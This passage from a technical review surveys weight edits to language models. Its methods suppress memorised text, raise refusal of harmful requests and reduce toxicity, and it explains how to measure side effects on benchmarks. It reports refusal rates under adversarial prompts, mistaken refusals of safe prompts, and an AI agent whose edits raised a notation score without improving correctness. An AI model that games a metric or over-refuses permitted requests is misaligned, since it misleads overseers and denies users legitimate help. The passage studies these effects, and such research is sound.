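BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those in its target set but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit generalized to the quotations much better. It also left the model with slightly lower perplexity, but in the 1B version of the model, perplexity was higher after the curvature edit (26.53) than after BalancedSubnet (25.41).

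The SVD results make it less clear how much the curvature information contributes. In the 7B model, the simpler SVD edit removed about as much recitation as the curvature edit, at about the same perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

The edited models also differed in what they wrote in place of memorised passages. After BalancedSubnet, the 7B model often repeated the word "measure" over and over, and it sometimes did this on ordinary text too. For example, it completed "The opposite of up is" with "down measure measure". After the curvature edit, the text was usually fluent. The model placed Privet Drive, from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in London. But it still recited the preamble to the United States Constitution, perhaps because text that appears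 so often in the training data no longer depends on rarely used directions.

Computing A and G requires no memorised examples, but Merullo and colleagues used such examples to choose which layers to edit. Recitation also partly returned when they changed the position of the prompt. This change raised the average length of exactly reproduced text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens in the model given the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 in the model edited with BalancedSubnet. They do not claim to have erased the memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

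### What the curvature edit costs

The 20% rise in perplexity gives little idea of which abilities the edit damaged. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited 7B model's scores with the original's on a selection of benchmarks:

| Type of task | Retention |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Open-book questions (the prompt includes a source) | 93% to 99% |
| Closed-book questions (the model must recall the fact) | 74% to 86% |
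| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

TriviaQA can test both kinds of factual question. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to rely on memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model had lost some of the facts stored in its weights, but it could still find an answer in a text.

Accuracy fell most in mathematics. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, it fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, it fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and the model lost more than half of its lead over guessing in mathematics. Business, chemistry and physics, which also involve calculation, fell by 3.7 to 5.7 percentage points, while computer science stayed at about 26%. The average over all fourteen subjects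 fell by only 2.6 points, so it understates the loss in mathematics.

The results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, follow the same pattern. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on evaluating true-or-false expressions. Other reasoning tasks declined less than arithmetic and counting did. The model kept 93% of its score on ordering seven objects from clues and 88% on working out whether a series of steps leads back to the start.

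One GSM8K problem shows how narrow the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both worked out, in the same words, that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. The original model then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 260, but the edited model got 220.

Merullo and colleagues also give an example of improved reasoning, which is less convincing. The task was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "True" and the edited one "False", but the edited model reached the right answer through two mistakes. It claimed that "False or not (True)" is true, and it combined the parts in the wrong order. The gain on these expressions was also small, at 4.8 points. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, so each task seems to have had 250 questions,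 and the gain amounts to 12 of them.

Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It changed by only a few points for frequent relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78% relative to the original model for a rarer one, a company's chief executive. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

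The theory of averaging would explain this. If few texts mention a fact, the directions that store it have a low average curvature, and the edit removes them along with the memorised passages. Arithmetic is harder to explain. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise method that relies on directions it uses for few other texts. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. An editor could in principle preserve arithmetic by including more of it in the text used to compute A and G, which would raise the curvature of the directions it relies on.

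BalancedSubnet preserved these abilities better, scoring 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on closed-book TriviaQA after the edit. But it did more damage elsewhere, lowering scores on adjective order from 77.2% to 58.8% and on sorting words alphabetically from 13.6% to 0.4%. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the editor is more concerned about recitation of unknown passages or the loss of facts and arithmetic.

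### Turning steering vectors into weight edits

The curvature edit does not start from a particular behaviour, which suits suppressing recitation but not, say, a tendency to answer harmful requests. Suppressing that tendency requires a direction that represents it. Steering already provides one, and *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts it into changes to the weights.

They first compute a steering vector v for the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer. Each v is that part's average output on responses that show the desired behaviour minus its average output on responses that don't. For safety, they use refusals of harmful requests as the desired responses and helpful answers to harmless questions as the others. The two groups differ in topic as well as in refusal, so v may represent some of both.

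Each attention head and each feed-forward neuron then gets its own rank-one update,

ΔW_i = λ_i v̂_i k̂_iᵀ.

Here W_i is the part of the weights through which the component adds to the residual stream. The vectors v̂_i and k̂_i are the steering vector v_i and the product W_iᵀ v_i, each scaled to length 1. Using k̂_i makes the edit act most on inputs to which the component already responded strongly along v_i.

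The factor λ_i sets the strength of the edit and depends on g_i, the cosine between v_i and the component's output for its average input:

λ_i = sign(g_i) × max(|g_i| − ρs, 0) / (ρ(1 − s)).

The editor chooses ρ and s. A larger ρ makes the whole edit weaker, and for a given ρ, a larger s limits it to fewer components. With ρ = 0.8 and s = 0.5, a component changes only if |g_i| is above 0.4. A g_i of 0.6 gives λ_i = 0.5, 0.3 gives zero, and −0.5 gives −0.25.

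For a single neuron, the formula is simpler. The neuron's only input is its activation, so k̂_i is +1 or −1. If the average activation is positive, the signs cancel and the edit adds |λ_i| v̂_i to the output vector. This reduces the neuron's effect if it worked against the desired behaviour and increases it if it worked in favour. The effect of the added term scales with the neuron's activation, so this is the conditional steering that Koltcov and colleagues described.

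The next table compares the edit with the study's main form of steering. The first score is the share of harmful requests the model refuses when adversarial text is added to them, and the second is its average accuracy on tests of common sense, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unedited | 49.9% | 35.5% |
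| | Edited | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Unedited | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| | Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| | Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| | Edited | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Unedited | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| | Steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| | Edited | 98.2% | 76.0% |

The edit produced many more refusals than steering did at a similar level of accuracy. It barely lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on these tests, but it reduced the 70B Llama model's average accuracy by nearly a third, and GSM8K fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. In that Llama model, steering at strength 1.0 achieved most of steering's benefit and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An editor who needs a refusal rate above 90% may accept the larger loss, but the edit is no improvement for someone satisfied with 79%.

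More refusals could mean that the model refuses everything. To test this, Sun and colleagues used about 1,000 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of them before the edit and 66.4% after it. Steering led to a similar rate of mistaken refusals (65.8%), but the edited model was much better at distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones. It refused 88.1% of the harmful requests, while the steered model refused only 60.5%.

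The changes that improved safety were concentrated in a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers, and few were in neurons. When Sun and colleagues edited only neurons, refusals rose less and accuracy fell sooner. The edit also had to be small. With s = 0, which removes the threshold and spreads the edit across nearly all components, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 0.05% of harmful requests and averaged 6.3% on the accuracy tests.

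Protecting other behaviour too strictly may leave an edit with almost no effect. AlphaEdit, a factual editing method, restricts its changes to directions that the examples in a preservation set don't use. When Sun and colleagues adapted it to refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, average accuracy stayed at about 35%, but refusals rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They attribute this to an overly tight restriction and to AlphaEdit changing only one feed-forward layer, whereas safety depends on attention and feed-forward parts in many layers. Their comparison doesn't test these explanations separately.

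The method can also make a model prefer true statements. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one on 40.3% of questions before the edit and 53.1% after it, while average accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. The steering vector came from responses that another model had labelled true or false. With labels from a different judge, 83.8% of which matched the originals, the edited model scored 50.6% and average accuracy was 66.3%. The edit therefore worked with both sets of labels, but the labels affected how much it helped and whether it lowered average accuracy.

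### Switching neurons on

Edits usually try to weaken the neurons behind a behaviour. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, instead activate neurons that are normally inactive when the behaviour occurs. They train a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic text from the model's internal state, which it does with about 90% accuracy on new examples. The probe's weights give a direction p for toxic text. The method then finds the rows of W_gate that point most strongly away from p and adds a multiple of p to each:

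w′ = w + c p.

For an input x, the edit changes the neuron's gate number from w·x to w·x + c(p·x). If w·x is −2, p·x is 3 and c is 1, the gate number rises from −2 to 1, and its value after SiLU rises from −0.24 to 0.73. If p·x is zero, nothing changes. The edit's effect therefore depends on the input, even though the edit is stored in the weights and needs no extra code.

Wang and colleagues edited 16,384 of the 352,256 gate rows in Llama-2-7B, changing 67 million weights, or about 1% of the model. The share of toxic continuations on a set of difficult prompts fell from 51.4% to 5.17%, compared with 8.5% after direct preference optimisation. On a second benchmark, ToxiGen, toxicity fell from 79.1% to 39.9%, compared with 68.7% after direct preference optimisation. The method was less effective against adversarial prompts, raising the chat model's rate of resistance from 64.6% to 77.4%.

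It is not obvious why the method works. The choice of rows does not depend on a neuron's output vector, so it has the same sign problem as BiasScore and H-Neurons. Neurons that are inactive on toxic text do not necessarily push the model towards other text.

Wang and colleagues report that the edited model kept its general abilities, including common sense, question answering and mathematics. The mathematics test, GSM8K, could not have revealed much damage, because the unedited Llama-2-7B solved only 14.6% of the problems.

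### Rank-one edits against toxicity

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, use a single rank-one update in each of several layers. Their method, TRNE, chooses the layers in which gradients are much larger on toxic prompts than on neutral ones. It then computes the average input to the layer's output matrix on toxic prompts (μ_T) and on neutral prompts (μ_N), and changes the matrix to

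W′ = W − c δ μ_Tᵀ / (‖μ_T‖² + ε), where δ = μ_T − μ_N.

For an input x, the edit subtracts δ times c(μ_T·x) / ‖μ_T‖², ignoring the tiny ε. An input equal to μ_T therefore gets the full correction c δ, and an input at right angles to μ_T gets none. (The formula cannot apply exactly as printed to a feed-forward layer, where W has inputs and outputs of different lengths and δ would need to match the outputs.)

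Beniwal and Singh argue that the edit leaves neutral text unchanged because neutral text is at right angles to μ_T, the average toxic input. But toxic and neutral sentences have a lot in common, so μ_T may be similar to the average neutral input, μ_N. In a toy layer with μ_T = (3, 1) and μ_N = (3, 0), the direction to remove is δ = (0, 1), and neutral text gets (3 × 3 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 90% of the correction meant for toxic text. Using δ instead of μ_T to detect toxic text would avoid this in the toy layer, since δ·μ_N is zero.

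This overlap might help explain why the edits were so sensitive to strength. The examples below come from feed-forward edits to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A classifier called PolyGuard measured the share of unsafe responses.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength c | Unsafe responses | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
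| TinyLlama-1.1B | 10 | 2 | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% → 0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

The mild edits gave modest improvements, and the only edit that removed all unsafe responses also destroyed the model. Beniwal and Singh attribute the absence of unsafe responses to incoherent output. The same settings raised Gemma-2-2B's perplexity to 1,745, but the share of its responses that PolyGuard classed as unsafe rose by 21 percentage points. A safety classifier can therefore give a collapsed model a very good or very bad score.

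Classifiers can also disagree about models that still work. Editing attention layers improved scores from Llama Guard, another safety classifier, but worsened scores from PolyGuard. Beniwal and Singh suggest that PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers. They measured side effects only with perplexity, so the mild edits may have damaged abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

### Editing a neuron's effect on one word

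*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) targets a neuron's effect on a single token. Its method, OVE, chooses a token in a passage that the model reproduces from memory. It then finds neurons that help produce that token and changes their output vectors so that they suppress it.

The model gives each token s a score by comparing the residual stream with a vector u_s. These vectors are the columns of a matrix W_U. A neuron with output vector v therefore raises the token's score directly by u_s·v for each unit of activation. Ideally, an edit would change this number by a chosen amount and leave the neuron's effect on every other token alone. That is usually impossible, because a model has many more tokens than dimensions. OVE instead uses the change to v that comes closest in the least-squares sense:

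Δv = r (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_s,

where r is the requested change. The token's score actually changes by c_s r, where c_s = u_sᵀ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_s is between 0 and 1.

If three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the editor requests a change of −1 in the third token's score, the formula gives Δv = (−0.3, −0.4). The third token's score falls by 0.5, half the requested amount, and the scores of the other two fall by 0.3 and 0.4. Tokens whose vectors resemble those of many others are hard to suppress without affecting the rest.

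Hakimi and colleagues compensate by requesting a much larger change than they need. If a neuron supports the token, they ask for an effect 20 times as large in the opposite direction, and the edit multiplies the original effect by 1 − 21c_s. This factor is −3.2 at c_s = 0.2, so the neuron strongly opposes the token, but it is 0.79 at c_s = 0.01, so most of the support remains. The measured results follow the same pattern, with all 28 passages whose edits had a median c_s below 0.05 remaining recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages with a median of at least 0.20. The main version of the method therefore searches the passage for the tokens it can suppress most for a given change to the weights.

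OVE is a much stronger intervention than zeroing a neuron. Zeroing only removes the neuron's support for the token, while OVE can make the neuron strongly suppress it. An earlier abstract by Hakimi and colleagues reported 2.7 times as much suppression as from zeroing the same neurons. Some of that advantage may come from the strength of the edit rather than from limiting it to one direction.

The earlier abstract also reported suppressing up to 87.9% of 6,831 memorised sequences. The revised study checked whether OLMo-7B produced those sequences when it wrote the whole continuation itself, without being shown the correct previous token at each step, and found that it did so for only 634. Sequences the model would not have recited anyway should not count as suppressed by the edit. The two versions also use different methods, so their suppression rates are not directly comparable.

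For the 634 real cases, Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 outputs per passage in several ways and counted a passage as recoverable if any output came close to the original. They compared OVE, which made at most 5 or at most 20 changes per passage, with REVS, an earlier method that also edits output vectors but makes about 376.

| Measure | OVE, 5 changes | OVE, 20 changes | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
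| Passages still recoverable | 24.5% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Damage to other uses of the same tokens | 19.3% | 53.3% | 4.1% |
| Recoverable after 100 edits to one model | 3.7% | 0.3% | 26.0% |
| Average rise in perplexity after 100 edits | 52.9 | 255.2 | 2.1 |

When the model always chose its most likely next token, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than OVE with five changes (12.6% against 14.5%), but OVE left fewer once the test included other ways of generating text. REVS also left fewer on all three other models in the study, so OVE's advantage may be specific to OLMo-7B.

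The first two rows of the table come from edits made one at a time, with the original weights restored after each passage. When Hakimi and colleagues left the edits in place, the damage was small at first and then grew sharply. After 50 edits with five changes each, perplexity had risen by 1.3 points from 16.6, and accuracy on three general tests had fallen by at most 2.2 points. After 100 edits, accuracy had fallen by 7 to 15 points. The low share of recoverable passages after 100 edits may be partly because the model had become worse at writing anything. The damage also depended on the order of the edits. The same 100 edits raised perplexity by 1.5 points in one order and by 108 in another.

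A single edit also had side effects, but they barely showed up in general tests. With five changes, accuracy on the three tests moved by less than 0.4 points. Hakimi and colleagues found damage of up to 19.3% on other sentences where a suppressed token was the correct next word and the original model had predicted it.

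## How are side effects on benchmarks measured?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. To measure side effects, researchers test the original model and the edited one on the same benchmark and compare the scores. The edit has to be the only difference between the two runs. The reported loss still depends on which benchmark the researchers choose, how the software reads the answers and how they report the result.

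### A fair comparison

Four studies from November 2026 edited the same small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The unedited model solved 7.9% of them in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi and colleagues. It solved 6.7% in Kundu's replication, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, and 8.35% in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, an extension by Hu, Tang and colleagues. It solved 15.4% in Syed's *A Bias in Disguise*. Syed limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, while Takehi and colleagues allowed 32,768 and penalised tokens that had already appeared. Comparing Syed's unedited score with an edited score from one of the other studies would introduce an error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

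The settings can also determine which of two edits looks better. Syed and Takehi et al. both tried to keep the model from repeating itself all the way to the token limit. With Syed's settings, Takehi et al.'s edited model scored about 19% and Syed's scored 45.5%. With the longer limit and the penalty, they scored 52.1% and 45.6%. Syed's edit makes the model finish early, so a longer limit improves its score little.

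A model's benchmark score can depend on the computer and software used to run it. Koltcov and colleagues gave the unedited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct the same 50 differential equations on two computers with different software versions. It solved 88% on one and 80% on the other, even though it always chose its most likely next token instead of sampling at random. On a larger set of 150 problems, only 70 answers were identical on both computers. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, which may then change everything after it. Koltcov and colleagues therefore compared each edited model with the original on the same machine.

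A sound test also keeps the final questions separate from the data used to choose the edit, including the target set, the preservation set and any development questions used to pick the best of several versions. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent edit the Qwen model under a limit on side effects, and all eight final versions stayed within the limit on the development problems. Three of the eight exceeded it on a new set of problems, and two did on a second new set. Each version that failed had passed during development by a margin of less than one problem.

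Hu and colleagues found larger gaps when they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit two Qwen models. Astra's best edit for mathematics raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on development problems from 54.7% to 84.4%, but lowered its MATH-500 score from 97.7% to 97.4%. The development problems were evidently harder for this model, so the gap is only partly due to chance in picking the best candidate. Astra rejected this edit after further checks, and it kept the original weights in 6 of the 16 searches.

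### Testing several strengths

A weaker edit usually does less damage because it changes less. To compare two edits fairly, an editor has to measure the damage from each at the same level of suppression. If the full edit changes the weights from W to W + Δ, the editor can test W + sΔ for several strengths s, where 0 is the original model and 1 is the full edit. For an edit that zeroes neurons, this means scaling the neurons by α = 1 − s. Plotting the drop in benchmark scores against suppression gives a curve for each edit, and the better edit is the one with the smaller drop at the level of suppression the editor needs.

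Koltcov and colleagues edited the Qwen model to write formulas in the notation of the reference answers, and measured notation separately from whether the solutions were correct. They scored notation with BLEU, which compares short sequences of symbols in the model's answer with those in the reference and gives a score from 0 to 1.

| Strength s | BLEU, second-order equations | Correct, second-order equations | BLEU, polynomial equations |
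|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 88% | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 86% | 0.373 |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 78% | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 80% | 0.589 |
| 1.25 | 0.578 | 64% | 0.938 |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 40% | 0.942 |

The table shows that the share of correct solutions on second-order equations falls steeply once the strength s goes above 1. A test at s = 1 alone would miss this and show only a clear improvement in notation and a modest loss of correct solutions. The notation score on second-order equations peaks at 0.75. On polynomial equations, most of the gain in notation comes between 1 and 1.25, where the model starts failing at second-order equations.

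The best strength can also be well below full strength. Using Takehi and colleagues' settings, Syed added a second edit to their edited model at different strengths. The combined model scored 59.8% on MATH-500 with the second edit at quarter strength, 62.2% at half strength and 49.7% at full strength.

### How MMLU works

MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Professional law has 1,534 questions, while abstract algebra has 100.

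Some test programs average MMLU accuracy over all the questions, and others average it over the 57 subjects. If an edit lowered accuracy in professional law by 20 points and changed nothing else, the average over questions would fall by 2.2 points and the average over subjects by 0.4. The same loss in abstract algebra would lower the average over questions by 0.1 points and the average over subjects by 0.4.

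Software commonly scores multiple-choice answers in one of two ways. In the first, it compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most likely letter as the answer. This method always produces an answer, so a model that can only write nonsense still gets about 25%. In the second, the model writes its answer and the software looks for a letter in the text. This also tests whether the model can still write a usable answer, though a right answer in an unexpected form may count as wrong.

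The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about an edit. In another experiment by Koltcov and colleagues, the Qwen model sorted short comments into seven emotions. The AI agent tried to remove as many neurons as possible without lowering F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1. One of its edits switched off the feed-forward layers in six of the model's 28 layers. When the software picked the most probable of the seven labels, F1 on new comments rose from 0.179 to 0.198, so the edit looked harmless. But when the model wrote its own answers, the share that named one of the seven emotions fell from 39% to 2%, and F1 fell from 0.099 to 0.015. The original model was hardly better than guessing, so the probability score could not have fallen much.

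MMLU also contains mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates, from a sample checked by hand, that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key or unclear wording. In virology, more than half of the checked questions had one. These errors mostly cancel out when comparing a model before and after editing, because both versions answer the same questions. However, they limit the score a model can reach by knowing the right answers to probably around 95%.

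Leading models have scored around 90% on MMLU since 2024, so it can no longer show which of them knows more. It is still useful for detecting damage, since a score of 90% can drop a lot. A steady score is weaker evidence that a model is undamaged, because a strong model may answer many of the questions so confidently that moderate damage doesn't change its choice, and it may have seen some of them during training. Scores are also getting high on MMLU-Pro, the harder version with up to ten options per question. Qwen3.5-9B scored 82.9% on it in Hu and colleagues' tests, though the 0.8B model scored only 34.2%.

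### Reporting the same loss in different ways

Suppose an edit lowers a model's MMLU score from 65% to 60%. The net accuracy change is −5 points. Retention is 60 / 65 = 92.3%, which suggests that the model has lost about a thirteenth of what it could do. But it would have scored 25% without knowing anything, and that part of the score was never at risk. Chance-corrected retention leaves it out:

R = (edited score − g) / (original score − g),

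where g is the score expected from guessing. Here R = (60 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 87.5%, so the model has lost an eighth of its lead over guessing.

A simple model of test-taking leads to the same number. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k) / 4. A score of 65% means that k is 53.3%, and a score of 60% means that k is 46.7%, which is 87.5% of 53.3%. So a fall of 5 points corresponds to forgetting the answers to 6.7% of all questions, because the model still guesses some of the forgotten ones correctly. (Real models often have partial knowledge and can rule out one or two options, so this is only an approximation.)

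The same result could also be reported as a rise in the error rate from 35% to 40%, an increase of 14%. All of these figures are correct, but an editor who wants the edit to look safe will prefer 92.3%. The choice matters more when the original score is closer to chance. Pochinkov and Schoots's edit of Llama-2-7B lowered MMLU from 33.6% to 33.0%, which is a retention of 98.2% but a chance-corrected retention of 93.0%. When the original score is this close to chance, a few lucky answers can also change the corrected figure a lot. The safest practice is to report both raw scores, the number of questions and the score expected from guessing, so that readers can calculate the rest.

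### What other tests add

The formula for perplexity, a model's error in predicting ordinary text, is

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. Every token in the text counts, so perplexity can reveal small changes that leave all the answers to a multiple-choice test the same. It doesn't depend on the format of an answer either.

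Perplexity can miss damage to specific abilities because most tokens are easy words that take little knowledge or reasoning to predict. For example, the rise in perplexity after Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit did not show that mathematics had suffered far more than logical reasoning. The model also predicts each token from the original text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

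GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, each of which requires the model to write out several steps and reach a number. Guessing scores close to zero, and one wrong step usually spoils the answer. If a problem takes eight steps and each one succeeds 99% of the time, the model solves 92% of such problems. If an edit lowers the success rate to 97%, the model solves only 78%. Real steps aren't independent, but the example shows why damage too small to notice in a single step can make many more answers wrong.

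IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, using 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It can detect a decline in the model's ability to meet such requirements that knowledge tests miss, but it doesn't measure the quality of the content.

Code tests such as HumanEval run the model's program on inputs with known outputs, so a single misplaced symbol can make it fail. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which makes moderate losses hard to confirm. One of Syed's edits lowered the Qwen model's score from 34.1% to 29.3%, a loss of eight problems. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15).

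### What studies of factual editing found

After replacing facts in a model, researchers used to check for side effects by asking it a few unrelated questions. In 2024, two studies tested edited models more broadly and found that the damage grows as edits accumulate.

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested three edited models on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and sentiment analysis. With ROME, which changes one fact at a time, performance fluctuated and tended to fall as the number of edits rose. With KN, which changes the neurons that seem to store a fact, LLaMA-1 7B's performance fell to nearly zero on all eight tasks after a single edit. Gu and colleagues concluded that the edits change the weights too much and make the model fit the new facts at the expense of its other abilities. Their remedy, RECT,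 keeps only the changes that are largest relative to the original weights. It greatly reduced the side effects and kept more than 94% of the editing success.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how many edits a model can take. The table gives some of its results for Llama-2-7B. PMET, like MEMIT, is a method for editing many facts.

| Method and number of edits | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
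|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.4% | 59.2% |
| ROME, 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 56.3% |
| ROME, 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| ROME, 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| MEMIT, 50 | 45.7% | 15.1% | 59.1% |
| MEMIT, 100 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 53.7% |
| MEMIT, 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET, 1,000 | 45.7% | 13.2% | 58.2% |

The scores of zero mean that the models had stopped writing usable answers, as also happened when critical neurons were removed. After 10,000 edits, models responded to any input with either nothing or random characters. The zeros therefore don't show that the models had lost all the knowledge being tested.

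Correcting for chance changes which ability seems to have survived best. After 50 ROME edits, uncorrected retention was 59% on MMLU, 34% on CommonsenseQA (a five-option test of everyday reasoning) and 29% on GSM8K. After correction, it was about 10% on MMLU, 1% on CommonsenseQA and still 29% on GSM8K. The corrected figures may be somewhat too low, because a model that sometimes gives no usable answer gains less from guessing than the correction assumes.

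Li and colleagues' table includes exceptions to their conclusion that editing affects different abilities roughly equally. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had lost 3% of its MMLU score and 32% of its GSM8K score. The gap was wider for Mistral-7B edited with PMET. After ten edits, its MMLU score had barely moved (62.3% to 62.0%), while its CommonsenseQA score had dropped from 69.5% to 37.9%. Someone measuring only MMLU would have had no warning before both scores fell to zero at 20 edits.

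The results also depend heavily on the combination of method and model. PMET was safe for 1,000 edits in Llama-2-7B but ruined Mistral-7B within 20. Li and colleagues report that larger models have fewer side effects, but they found this with ROME and not with MEMIT or PMET.

Later work also cast doubt on the benefits of factual editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edits corrected only 38.5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's wrong answers on average, although earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. Much of the difference came from how those studies tested the models. They fed the model the correct answer token by token, so it never had to build on its own mistakes, and they cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. Both practices hide errors that a user would see. For example, the success rate of GRACE, which stores corrections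 in added parameters, fell from 98% to 1% under realistic conditions, mainly because the model wrote something false after the correct answer. These testing practices could also hide an edit's side effects.

Yang and colleagues tested single edits on unrelated questions and found only minor side effects. But when they made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate dropped to about 10%. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit are designed to prevent this damage, but it still accumulates with edits that suppress text, as Hakimi and colleagues found in OLMo-7B.

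### Random controls and edits by AI agents

An editor needs a random control to tell whether an effect depends on the weights they chose, because a before-and-after test can't show this. The control is an edit of the same size and shape applied to randomly chosen weights. If it suppresses the behaviour just as well, the method for choosing weights made no difference. If it causes just as much damage elsewhere, the damage comes from making an edit of that size.

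Koltcov and colleagues used two such controls for the agent's edit to 64 output vectors. The first changed random columns in the same layers and had almost no effect on BLEU. The second changed the agent's columns in a random direction, and BLEU was 0.457, slightly below the original model's 0.461. The edit therefore worked because of the direction in which the agent changed the columns, and the choice of columns alone was not enough.

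They also tried to get the same result without editing the weights, by prompting the model to use the reference notation. BLEU didn't rise, and on new problems the share of correct solutions to second-order equations fell from 80% to between 72% and 74%. None of the model's 119 answers used the notation for constants that the prompt specified.

The most useful control was a second measure that the agent couldn't see. BLEU compares notation, so a wrong solution can outscore a correct one. Koltcov and colleagues therefore used algebra software to put each solution back into its equation. They counted a solution as correct if it had the right number of constants and satisfied the equation at five points. In three separate runs, the agent's edits improved the notation but not the mathematics. BLEU on new second-order equations rose by 0.110 to 0.145, while 76% to 83% of solutions were correct,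 compared with 81% for the original model.

The agent had raised BLEU, as instructed. But BLEU also proved unreliable as a check on side effects. When the agent removed 22% of the model's feed-forward neurons in a separate task, BLEU on second-order development problems hardly changed (0.461 to 0.457), while the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 72%. On another type of equation, the measured drop in BLEU from the same edit was either 0.059 or only 0.003, depending on how the researchers wrote the reference answers.

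A gain on a benchmark can also be real. In the emotion task, the agent's best edit for accuracy raised F1 on new comments from 0.100 to 0.451. A control edit that only forced the model to answer with one of the seven labels left F1 at 0.101, so most of the gain came from choosing better labels. A standard statistical procedure reached 0.424 using the rows that the agent had selected.

Takehi and colleagues' earlier result was more striking, but they reported no random control. GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, about 0.015% of the model, and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Scores also rose on GSM8K (13.8% to 67.1%) and IFEval (21.0% to 62.3%), presumably because looping had kept the model from finishing those answers too.

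Syed worked out from the published weights what the edit does. In each of two layers, it changes 64 columns of the output matrix W to

W′ = W − 6 u uᵀ W,

where u is a direction of length 1. Subtracting u uᵀ W once would project out u. Subtracting it six times multiplies the part along u by 1 − 6 = −5, so the edit reverses that part and makes it five times as large. These neurons write 40% to 56% more along u when the model is looping than when it finishes, which suggests that Astra had found a relevant direction. A proper control would apply the same formula with a random u.

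Syed ran a different control to test whether the location of an edit matters, training only a limited number of weights on the model's own correct answers. The table gives the MATH-500 scores with the shorter token limit, where the original model scored 15.4%.

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

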